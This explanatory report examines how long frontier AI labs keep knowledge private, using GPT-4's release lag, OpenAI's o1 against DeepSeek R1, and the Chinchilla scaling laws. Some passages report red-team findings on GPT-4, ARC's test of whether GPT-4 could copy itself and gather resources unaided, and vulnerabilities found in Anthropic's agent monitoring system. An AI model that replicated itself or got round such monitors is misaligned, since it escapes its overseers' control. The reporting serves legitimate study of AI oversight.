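# How far frontier AI labs' private knowledge runs ahead of outside researchers', and how long the lead lasts

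## What labs know first, and how the lead can be measured

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, the best known being OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their staff work with new models before anyone else does, and they know things about training, testing and accidents that the companies publish late or keep to themselves. Outside researchers, who neither work at the lab nor have confidential access to it, rely on what it releases and what leaks. The lab's informational lead is what its staff know that outside researchers do not yet know.

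The lead matters because people at the labs sometimes say they base their views of the risk from advanced AI on things outsiders have not seen. In November 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that outsiders struggle to judge how fast progress is accelerating because most research happens inside the labs. He was commenting on a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which found that development at Anthropic was about twice as fast as a year earlier. He conceded that Anthropic had redacted much of the study, which made METR's work harder to check. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained that insiders had already been "shouting from the rooftops" about what their private information meant,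 and wondered why readers had needed the study to believe them.

One answer is that a claim nobody outside can check is weak evidence for anyone who doesn't already trust the speaker. Insiders also disagree about how much their access matters. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck and Anders report that some lab employees they know moderately changed their views on risk because of what they saw at work, while others said the private information didn't make a big difference. This raises the question of how much insiders can see that outsiders can't, and how long that lead lasts.

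### From pretraining to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how general-purpose models are developed in stages. The lab first collects and filters data. It then pretrains the model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge.

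Outsiders can learn very little at this point. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 disclosure items and found that training data and training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) are among the subjects companies are most opaque about. Even the fact that a run is under way has commercial value. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists early knowledge of a new pretraining run among the things a competitor could exploit.

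In post-training, the lab refines the base model. It may train the model further on selected examples, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs the lab wants and penalises others. Developers typically alternate between training and testing until the results satisfy them. Testing therefore begins well before the model is finished, and staff accumulate a record of intermediate versions, abandoned training recipes and odd behaviour. Most of that record would not ordinarily reach the public, who see the finished model.

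Before release, the lab also tests the model for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour. It may give a few outsiders pre-release access, which lets them test the model before the public can use it, but Wan and colleagues found that only some companies do this. Everyone else usually waits for the system card, the document in which a lab reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Companies tend to publish test results but disclose much less about their methods, and outsiders often lack the detail they would need to repeat a test.

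Meanwhile the staff may already be using the model in their own work. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as models that the companies apparently used internally before release. Definitions of internal deployment vary. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) restricts the term to systems available only to the organisation that developed them. Charnock and colleagues include any model that does privileged work inside a lab, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can buy the same model. The broader definition is more useful here because a lab keeps learning from its own use of a model after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that public knowledge of how the most advanced models are built, tested and used is generally limited, particularly for systems deployed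 internally.

Once a model is released, anyone with an account can probe its abilities and behaviour, but release doesn't reveal the training data. It also creates a new gap, because the lab can now see how customers use the model and outsiders mostly cannot. Some systems are never released. Stix and colleagues note that Meta used TestGen-LLM, a code-testing model, only on its own Instagram and Facebook platforms. Outsiders know of it from an academic paper.

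The release lag is the time between the end of training and public release. It is longer when measured from the end of pretraining, because it then includes the months of post-training, when the lab had no finished product but already had a good idea of what the base model could do.

### Four kinds of private knowledge

A lab's lead in knowing what its model can do is the shortest of its leads, because thousands of people can test the model once it is public. The lead lasts longer if the lab sells a weaker version and keeps the strong one. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, one participant predicted that labs would train a large base model, never release it, and use its outputs to train the cheaper models they sell (distillation). Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected labs to keep models capable of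 AI research to themselves, and only 20% expected public release. These are forecasts from a small group, and the participants also named pressures to release, including the need for revenue and a culture of boasting.

Labs can keep training techniques, data mixtures and research findings private for much longer, because using a model does not reveal them. Buck and Anders think that advances in algorithms and architecture have historically mattered least for safety, since most of what researchers know about misaligned AI does not depend on such details. They put far more weight on how labs train models to behave well. Their example is character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. They say very little is public about how labs do it.

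A lab also knows how its models behave in tests and what has gone wrong with them in use. It decides which tests to run and which results to publish, so an outsider reading a clean report can't easily tell whether the model behaved well or the test missed a problem. Charnock and colleagues list information that outsiders would need, including how the lab has stress-tested its safeguards and how well the model can detect that it is being evaluated. An accident that harms somebody outside the company is harder to keep private, because the victim knows about it too.

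The last kind of knowledge is how much AI speeds up the lab's own research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that public benchmarks measure what models can do but cannot show this effect, which requires evidence from inside the companies. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the company's newest model as without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. No outsider could have run that poll, and outsiders learned its result in June, three months later. The figure is also a self-estimate by employees of the company that published it. Charnock and colleagues propose harder indicators, including the share of computing that goes to internal models, how long those models work without human steering, and what share of their changes to the training process a human expert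 reviews.

### Knowing about a model and being able to use it

Someone who has read every test result for an unreleased model knows a good deal about it but can't query it. A researcher with access can run a new experiment when a result looks strange, while someone with only the results has to hope the lab ran that experiment and wrote it down. Access to a strong model also helps people get their own work done, a benefit that has little to do with information. Buck and Anders leave it out when they estimate what an insider's knowledge is worth.

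Even after a model is released, staff may have access that customers don't. Labs experiment with "helpful-only" versions of their models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. Stix and colleagues explain that the public cannot use these versions, for security reasons. Outside researchers who want to know what a model could do without its safeguards therefore can't test the version that staff can.

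Outsiders given access to a lab can discover things the lab itself did not know. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A lab's informational lead includes only what its staff have noticed, which is less than what could be learned inside the lab.

### Who is outside, and how far

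The general public has system cards, the released models and the news, while well-connected researchers have considerably more. Buck, who describes himself as well connected, talks to lab employees all the time. Those he knows through AI safety mostly tell him only what their employers would approve of, but other researchers sometimes volunteer what seem to be important trade secrets. The labs' lead over someone like him is shorter than their lead over a newspaper reader or a professor without such friends, so an estimate of the lead means little unless it specifies which outsiders it refers to.

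California's SB 53 requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but according to Charnock and colleagues it does not specify what information about internal deployments they must disclose. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that officials can't independently find out which internal systems exist or what those systems can do, and would already need this information to demand it.

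Contracted testers and invited evaluators have even more access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers at Anthropic. Organisations in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Only METR has reached the top tier. Six of its researchers work inside the lab as embedded evaluators with nearly as much access as an employee, but they do not get customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture.

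The phrase "people inside the labs know" leaves open which people and which lab. An employee of one lab is an outsider to all the others and has to wait for a rival's announcement unless gossip arrives first. Employees may not have access to everything at their own lab either. Stix and colleagues distinguish systems open to the whole company from those open only to selected teams or to the leadership. Buck and Anders guess that a technical employee closes more than half of the knowledge gap between a well-connected outsider and the chief executive, which leaves a fair amount that the employee doesn't know.

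### Size and durability

The size of a lead is how far behind outsiders are at a given moment, measured in months or as the share of the relevant evidence they have not seen. Durability is how long a particular piece of knowledge stays private before the lab publishes it, someone else finds it independently, or it leaks. For example, according to Buck and Anders, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training data, before their competitor DeepMind published them. DeepMind's paper ended the secrecy for all three companies.

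If a lab published everything exactly three months late, outsiders would always be three months behind, and the lead's size and duration would be the same number. In practice, a lab may announce a test score within weeks but keep the data recipe secret for years. Months are a sensible unit for the lead on the score, but nobody can say when the lead on the recipe will end, so the share of the evidence that outsiders haven't seen describes it better.

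Nobody has measured that share directly, but the Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a rough idea. In 2025 the companies averaged 40 points out of 100, and a middle group that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI averaged 36. Every item counts for one point, so the water consumption of a training run weighs as much as the method of a risk test, and a score of 36 doesn't mean that outsiders miss 64% of what matters. The average was 58 the year before, but Wan and colleagues changed many of the questions and some of the companies for 2025, so the fall reflects both a change in companies' behaviour and a change in how the index measures it.

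A lead of a given number of months means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. Anthropic estimates that the length of task models can reliably complete doubles roughly every four months, compared with every seven on the earlier trend. If that length doubles every *D* months, an insider who is *L* months ahead sees models that handle tasks 2^(*L*/*D*) times as long. A four-month lead therefore meant tasks about 1.5 times as long on the old trend, and means tasks twice as long on the new one.

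Buck and Anders propose a unit that avoids some of these difficulties. They imagine a researcher choosing between a crystal ball that shows everything they would know *n* months from now and a job at a frontier lab, with the private information that normally comes with it. The crystal-ball measure is the *n* at which the researcher would value both equally, counting only what they would learn that helps make AI go well. This puts all kinds of private knowledge on one scale, weighted by usefulness. It also counts secrets that never come out, because the researcher compares how useful the two options are, and they need not contain the same information.

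The answer still depends on introspection and will differ from person to person. The options also differ in scope, since the ball shows future news from every lab and the rest of the world, while the job gives access to only one company's information. So *n* can be small even when that company has many secrets, if those secrets are worth little or the public news of the next few months is worth a lot.

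Measuring the lead in a particular case requires establishing what people inside the lab knew, when they learned it, when outsiders learned it, and what outsiders never learned. The date insiders learned something is often the hardest to establish from outside. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR, after an investigation for which Anthropic had opened its internal data, could name the months in which three unreleased Anthropic models finished training.

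Stix and colleagues cite a press interview in which an Anthropic employee said that the company had a model "as capable as ChatGPT" in May 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November of that year. If the employee was right, people at Anthropic knew that a chatbot of this quality was possible about six months before the public could see one. The public first read about Anthropic's model in 2023, when the interview appeared. The remark includes no test scores, so it does not settle how close the two models were.

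## GPT-4: seven months between training and release

The dates for GPT-4 are firmer than that interview remark because OpenAI published them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the model finished training in August 2022. The company released it on 14 March 2023, six and a half to seven and a half months later, depending on the day in August. When ChatGPT came out during that period, it ran on a weaker model, GPT-3.5, although OpenAI had already had GPT-4 for at least three months.

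### From August to March

"Finished training" probably means the end of pretraining. In a later explanation of its technology, OpenAI wrote that it spent six months before the release iterating on post-training. According to the system card, OpenAI also used data from earlier models, including ChatGPT, to train GPT-4 to make up fewer facts. ChatGPT had no public users before 30 November, which suggests that some of this training happened after that date. OpenAI staff ran adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March, four days before the release. The lag between the end of all training and the release may have been only days or weeks.

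The pretrained model already had much of the ability that impressed people in March. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that the base model and the post-trained model scored equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions. Anyone at OpenAI who ran those exams in August would have seen roughly the results that the public saw seven months later.

OpenAI also had a partial forecast before the run ended. Staff trained small models with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing and fitted a curve to their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text:

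*L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*

*C* is the computing used in training, *c* is the error that remains however much computing the lab adds, and *a* and *b* describe how fast the rest of the error shrinks. Shortly after the GPT-4 run began, staff extended the curve and accurately predicted the model's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which they had kept out of the training data.

Loss is a poor guide to which tasks a model can do, so OpenAI also tried to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. Staff set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and recorded their predictions before training ended. Most of the predictions were fairly accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. Other abilities remained hard to predict. For example, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones on a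 reasoning task called Hindsight Neglect, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI's staff therefore knew how well GPT-4 would predict text before they knew what it would be able to do.

OpenAI spent much of the seven months after training changing how GPT-4 behaved. People wrote sample answers and ranked the model's own, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model that scored GPT-4's output during reinforcement learning. For sensitive topics, OpenAI added a GPT-4 classifier that checked each answer against a written rubric and rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. By launch, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for content that OpenAI prohibits.

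OpenAI said in its launch announcement that it had been using GPT-4 internally for customer support, sales, content moderation and programming, and to help people evaluate the output of AI systems. It did not say when this use began.

OpenAI said in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that it had held GPT-4 back for more than six months to better understand the model's capabilities, benefits and risks. It had also asked forecasters with good track records how the release might speed up a race between AI developers. They predicted that either waiting another six months or publicizing the release more quietly would reduce that risk. OpenAI published the forecast in the system card but did not explain there why it did not wait longer. Outsiders could not judge whether seven months of work was necessary or enough, because they had nothing to test.

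### Who had early access

In August 2022 OpenAI began recruiting outside experts, eventually more than 50, to attack the model and look for dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming. Murgia (2023), in *OpenAI's red team*, interviewed over a dozen of them for the Financial Times. OpenAI paid most of the interviewees about $100 an hour. Each expert spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model over several months, which is at most about one working week, while employees could use it every day.

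The outside testers learned things about GPT-4 that nobody else outside OpenAI could have known. Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, got the model to suggest a new nerve agent. After he connected it to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, it also found a place to have the compound made. Roya Pakzad, who studies technology and human rights, found that GPT-4 invented more names, numbers and events in Farsi than in English. Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations asked about cyberattacks on military systems and got more detailed instructions than she had expected. She and other security testers saw the answers become considerably safer over the months of testing, and the public got only the safer version when OpenAI released the model in March.

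The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could survive and spread without human help. According to Time, Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022 and founded ARC's evaluation team, ARC Evals (later METR), that year. ARC Evals connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason in steps and delegate work to copies of itself. The researchers then tested whether such a program, given a cloud server and a little money, could earn more money and set up further copies. They found the model ineffective at this.

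OpenAI gave ARC several early versions of the model but did not let it fine-tune them (train them further) for the task. ARC also never had the released version, which could handle longer texts and was better at some kinds of problem-solving. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement would require testing the final model and having ARC do its own fine-tuning. The reassuring finding therefore applied only to the versions ARC tested.

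Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had early access to GPT-4. In Microsoft's *Reflections on AI and the future of human flourishing* (2023), chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz recalled first using the model in the autumn of 2022. He chaired the company's committee on responsible AI, whose leaders and engineers used their early access to study the model's risks and its effects on society. Horvitz was "awestruck" and compared the improvement over GPT-3.5 to a phase transition in physics. With OpenAI's support, he then invited 20 outside experts to try the model in confidence and write essays about it.

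Very little of this reached other outsiders before the launch. OpenAI summarised the findings of ARC and the red team in the system card, released with the model. The red-teamers' interviews appeared on 14 April 2023, and Microsoft published the essays between 30 May and 26 June. By then anyone could pay to use GPT-4. Early access informed several dozen people but did not shorten OpenAI's lead over everyone else.

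### What OpenAI withheld

The release let outsiders see what GPT-4 could do, but OpenAI still disclosed little about how it had made the model. The technical report describes a Transformer, the standard design for language models, pretrained on public and licensed data and then refined with human feedback. Citing competition and safety, OpenAI gave no further details of the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset or training method. Ben Schmidt, a vice president at Nomic AI, complained in a post quoted by Fortune (2023) that the 98-page paper disclosed nothing about the contents of the training set. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI told Fortune only that a larger model and more training data seemed to explain part of the improvement.

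The hardware was the least secret detail. Data Center Dynamics noted on release day that OpenAI trained its systems on Microsoft's cloud, and OpenAI said the two companies had designed a supercomputer together.

Estimates of the rest came later, from other sources. SemiAnalysis' *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, a report by a firm that studies the chip industry, argued that cost had become the obstacle to making conventional "dense" models larger, because they use every parameter to process every word. The alternative, a mixture of experts, uses only some of its parameters at a time. HackerNoon's *The Next Era of AI* repeats the figures that circulated: about 1.8 trillion parameters in a mixture of experts, 13 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training data, and 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days. HackerNoon is a weak source,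 and none of these numbers appears in OpenAI's technical report.

If the hardware figures are right, the training run took roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, assuming that the chips averaged a third of an A100's maximum speed of about 3.1 × 10^14 operations per second. The run would also have begun around May 2022, so the accurate forecast of GPT-4's loss would date from about ten months before the release.

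The leaked figures include how much text OpenAI used, in tokens, but not which text, how staff filtered and mixed it, or how they post-trained the model. A competitor could have learned from them how large a project GPT-4 had been, but would still have had to work out most of the recipe.

### What an outsider would have concluded in autumn 2022

An outsider who saw GPT-4's test results in autumn 2022 would have raised their estimate of what language models could do. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, GPT-4 answered 86.4% of questions correctly. The best outside system OpenAI listed in March 2023 scored 75.2%, so GPT-4 cut the share of wrong answers by almost half. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers, while GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom 10%. The gains were uneven. A specialised system still beat GPT-4 on one reading test, and GPT-4's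 rating in competitive programming was below the fifth percentile.

The accuracy of OpenAI's forecasts might have mattered more than the scores. It was evidence that more computing power would keep improving models fairly predictably, and that GPT-4 was therefore unlikely to be the last large step. This warning could have helped someone writing AI policy or planning how a school should set essays.

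The same information gave much less reason to expect an imminent catastrophe. ARC's result was negative. The cybersecurity testers found that GPT-4 could explain some vulnerabilities but was poor at building exploits for them. It saved people hours of research on weapons, but its answers were often too vague or inaccurate to use. An outsider who knew all this would have had good reason to worry sooner about misuse by ordinary users, but not to conclude that the model was about to escape human control.

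Personal impressions would have been less reliable than the measurements. Horvitz saw a phase transition, while OpenAI conceded in its launch announcement that the difference from GPT-3.5 "can be subtle" in casual conversation. Both could be right, since the gap showed mostly on harder tasks. But an outsider who heard only Horvitz's description would have struggled to tell how large the advance was.

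Knowing about GPT-4 did not help OpenAI foresee how people would respond to ChatGPT. Buck and Anders write that the reception seems to have surprised everyone, including the people who had worked on ChatGPT. They are outsiders recalling events, but there is a hint of the same thing in OpenAI's system card. The company wrote there that it had learned from recent releases (ChatGPT being the obvious example) that quiet publicity has limits when a new ability is easy for people to use.

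OpenAI's staff had built ChatGPT and had a much better model in reserve, but they misjudged how millions of strangers would behave, something the lab had no private data about. Forecasts of AI risk also depend partly on how quickly people adopt a technology and how competitors and governments react.

### Release lags after GPT-4

Developers seldom publish the date training ended, so few later cases can be compared with GPT-4. The table lists those for which the company or its chief executive gave at least an approximate date.

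| Model | What the company said about training | Public release | Release lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Trained about March 2022 | 30 November 2022, in ChatGPT | About 8 months |
| GPT-4 | Finished August 2022, probably pretraining | 14 March 2023 | 6½ to 7½ months |
| GPT-4o | Still in development in early March 2024 | 13 May 2024 | Under 2½ months from the end of development |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, if the remark meant the June version | 9 to 12 months before January 2025 | June 2024 | 2 to 5 months |
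| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, if the remark meant the October version | 9 to 12 months before January 2025 | October 2024 | 6 to 9 months |

The GPT-3.5 date comes from OpenAI's statement in March 2023 that it had trained the model "a year ago". For GPT-4o, OpenAI wrote that outside testers worked with versions at different stages of training from early March 2024. The model was therefore finished at most about two and a half months before its release, but pretraining could have ended much earlier. This figure isn't comparable to GPT-4's seven months because the two are measured from different stages.

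The two Claude rows are based on a single remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in January 2025 that Sonnet had been trained 9 to 12 months earlier. Anthropic had by then released two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one about seven months before his remark and the other about three. The lag between training and release was therefore two to five months if he meant the first model, or six to nine if he meant the second. He didn't specify whether "training" included post-training. The lag could have been anywhere from much shorter than GPT-4's to slightly longer.

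These dates can't show that lags had shortened by 2025. The judgement of people who follow the labs closely is better evidence. Buck and Anders think companies now tend to release models soon after finishing training and evaluation, because competition has grown. They think this competition would probably now keep OpenAI from holding back a leading model for seven months, but they expect the pressure to weaken if one company pulls far ahead. In 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, which showed that a lab could still keep a leading model from the public.

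## OpenAI's reasoning models: how long a training method stayed secret

Most of GPT-4's training recipe stayed private. A later OpenAI project better shows how long a training method can stay secret, because a competitor found a similar method and published it. The project led to o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning model", which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers.

### From Q* to R1

OpenAI began this work well before the public heard of it. According to TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI's quest to make AI do anything for you*, the researcher Hunter Lightman joined OpenAI in 2022 and worked quietly on teaching models to solve high-school competition maths while his colleagues launched ChatGPT. The first public sign came on 22 November 2023, when Reuters published *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (Tong, Dastin and Hu, 2023). Citing two unnamed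 people familiar with the matter, the article reported that several researchers had written to OpenAI's board about a discovery they said could threaten humanity. *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough* (Hetzner, 2023) named the secret project as Q*.

The leak was of little use to outsiders. *Possible OpenAI's Q\* breakthrough*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, described a system that did very well at grade-school maths. It also repeated a guess, based on the name, that the system combined Q-learning, a type of reinforcement learning, with A\*, a search algorithm. Reinforcement learning turned out to be central to o1, but OpenAI's announcement of the model does not mention a search algorithm.

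OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, just under ten months after the Reuters report. Metz (2024) reported for Bloomberg that the model's internal name was Strawberry. In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, with a paper describing its training method. That was about four months after o1-preview and fourteen months after the first report of Q*.

Buck and Anders write that OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months, but their only evidence is that Q* existed by November 2023. They treat Q* as an early form of o1, which is plausible, although OpenAI did not mention Q* when it announced o1. A system that is good at grade-school maths is still much less capable than o1. In November 2023, staff probably had an early result that made the approach look promising, and they may have had it for some time before the press found out.

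In September 2024, OpenAI had a stronger model than the one it released. Its launch announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reports that the released model, o1-preview, solved 44.6% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high-school maths competition, with one attempt at each. The unreleased o1 solved 74.4%, and GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, solved 9.3%. Outsiders therefore knew the stronger model's scores at once but could not test it.

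### How the method works

Much of the groundwork was public. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, described o1 as an extension of a trick from a May 2022 paper, telling a model to think step by step to improve its answers. Sequoia Capital's introduction to its interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* said that combining language models with the kind of reinforcement learning behind the Go program AlphaGo was a "holy grail" for many labs. Researchers elsewhere had the idea too, but didn't know how well it would work.

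OpenAI has described its version only in outline, so the steps below follow DeepSeek's. Suppose the training question is "What is 17 × 24?" The model writes its reasoning and then a final answer. It makes several attempts, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. A program compares each final answer with the correct one, 408, and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

| What the model writes | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
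|---|---|---|---|
| 17 × 20 = 340; 17 × 4 = 68; 340 + 68 = 408 | 408 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 17 × 20 = 340; 17 × 4 = 58; 340 + 58 = 398 | 398 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 20 × 24 = 480; 480 − 24 = 456 | 456 | 0 | −0.58 |
| It must be about 400 | 400 | 0 | −0.58 |

The last column shows how much better or worse each attempt did than the group. For attempt *i* with reward *r*ᵢ,

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

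Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the text of the successful attempt a little more likely and the text of the others a little less likely. Over many thousands of questions, habits that tend to produce correct answers, such as splitting a sum into parts or checking a step, become more common.

The model's reasoning isn't graded, so an attempt that reaches 408 through two errors that cancel out gets the same reward as a sound one. The questions also have to be hard enough for the model to fail sometimes. If all four attempts were right, none would score higher than the others, and the model would learn nothing from the question.

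### What DeepSeek published

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) first applied this method to DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had only been pretrained. They gave it no worked examples of reasoning. At each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. It earned rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right places. For programming questions, the reward depended on whether the code passed a set of tests. The researchers left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically.

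DeepSeek called the result R1-Zero. During training, its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and words about checking and doubt, such as "mistake" and "verify", became five to seven times as frequent. The word "wait" hardly appeared early in training and became common only after about 8,000 of the 10,400 steps. The model learned to recheck its work without being shown examples, though its pretraining data contained a lot of mathematical text.

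R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained it first on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then with reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to generate many answers and kept the correct ones. DeepSeek then trained the base model again on about 600,000 of these answers and 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

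The table compares both models with the December 2024 version of o1. Scores are percentages except for Codeforces, which rates competitive programmers.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 77.9 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 (maths) | 95.9 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
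| Codeforces (programming contests) | 1444 | 2029 | 2061 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 12.2 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 30.3 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

According to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, R1 beat o1 on 5 of the 11 benchmarks for which DeepSeek gave both scores. The comparison isn't quite like for like, because DeepSeek had trouble reaching o1 from mainland China and used OpenAI's published figures for it. But the maths scores are so close that DeepSeek had clearly found a method about as good as OpenAI's for problems with checkable answers. o1 remained far ahead on factual recall.

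Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, wrote on X that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. Chen knew both methods, so this is useful confirmation, but he said only "some", which means DeepSeek may have missed others.

OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models and told the Financial Times it had proof, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, repeated the claim, but Fortune (2025) noted that he gave no details of the evidence. Guo and colleagues concede that some web pages in their pretraining data contained answers written by OpenAI models, but say they did not add such answers on purpose.

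Even if the accusation is true, it does not explain R1-Zero very well. The base model's training data ended in July 2024, two months before anyone outside OpenAI could use o1-preview, and OpenAI hid o1-preview's raw reasoning from users. DeepSeek could have picked up knowledge and style from older OpenAI models, but it couldn't have learned from them how OpenAI trained o1.

DeepSeek also kept some things private. It let anyone download R1 and R1-Zero, and a revised version of its paper gives the size of each set of training questions, including 26,000 in maths and 17,000 in programming. That version includes a few examples, but not the full sets of questions and answers. It puts the cost of the R1 work at $294,000, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour. This covers the reinforcement learning and the preparation of examples, but not the much larger job of pretraining the base model. The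 paper describes the base model's data only in general terms, as web pages and e-books.

### Three secrets that lasted different lengths of time

OpenAI kept three things secret: that the approach worked, how to make it work, and the details of the data and the scale of training. These became public at different times, and one is still not fully public. The durations in the table are measured from the Reuters report, so each is a minimum.

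| What OpenAI knew | How outsiders learned it | Time kept private |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on written reasoning works very well | OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 | Just under 10 months |
| A recipe that produces a model like o1 | DeepSeek published its own in January 2025 | About 14 months |
| The data and scale OpenAI used | Outsiders still lacked most of this in 2026 | More than 2 years |

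A company that sells a new ability reveals that the ability is possible. Before OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, a rival lab considering a large investment in reinforcement learning had to consider that it might fail. After the release, the rival's researchers knew that somebody had succeeded, and they had scores to aim for. When an experiment failed, they could also be more confident that the fault lay in their version of the method, and keep trying.

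OpenAI disclosed more than it had to when it announced o1. It said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning on the chain of thought, and it published graphs showing that the model's accuracy rose with more training and with more time to think. Competitors could learn from this which approach to take and that putting more computing into it would probably help. OpenAI did not disclose the training questions, the rules for rewards or the amount of computing. It also hid the raw chain of thought, citing competitive advantage as one of its reasons.

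The four months between o1-preview and R1 are a poor estimate of how long it takes to copy a method. In early 2024, DeepSeek researchers published the reinforcement learning algorithm they later used for R1, and they were already applying it to maths. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) cites the firm SemiAnalysis as saying that by mid-2024 every major lab was publishing research on giving models more time to think. DeepSeek may have been close to the method before OpenAI announced anything, so it's hard to say how much the announcement helped.

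The experiment also took little compute for a lab that already had a strong base model. Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours, or just over eight days, on 512 chips. A training method is harder to keep secret when several competitors have enough compute to test many variations of it.

Buck and Anders have heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed that other labs already knew about the method. This is hearsay, but it points to a problem with relying on insiders to estimate their own lead, since they can't see what their competitors haven't discovered.

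### An earlier case: the Chinchilla scaling laws

The Chinchilla scaling laws concern a more basic choice in pretraining, which is whether to use a fixed amount of computing to train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, March 2022) showed that DeepMind and its competitors had been making their models too large and training them on too little text.

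Computing *C*, the number of parameters *N* and the number of training tokens *D* are related approximately by *C* = 6*ND*. The researchers trained more than 400 models of different sizes and found that *N* and *D* should grow at the same rate as *C* increases. In Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, in *Chinchilla scaling*, researchers at Epoch AI give the resulting ratio for DeepMind's model as

*D* / *N* ≈ 20

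or about 20 tokens of text for every parameter. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, a ratio of only 1.7. DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, had a ratio of 1.1. DeepMind then used the same amount of computing as for Gopher to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The smaller model beat Gopher by more than seven percentage points on the MMLU test. Besiroglu and colleagues later found errors in one of the paper's three ways of estimating the law, but their corrected figures agreed with the other two.

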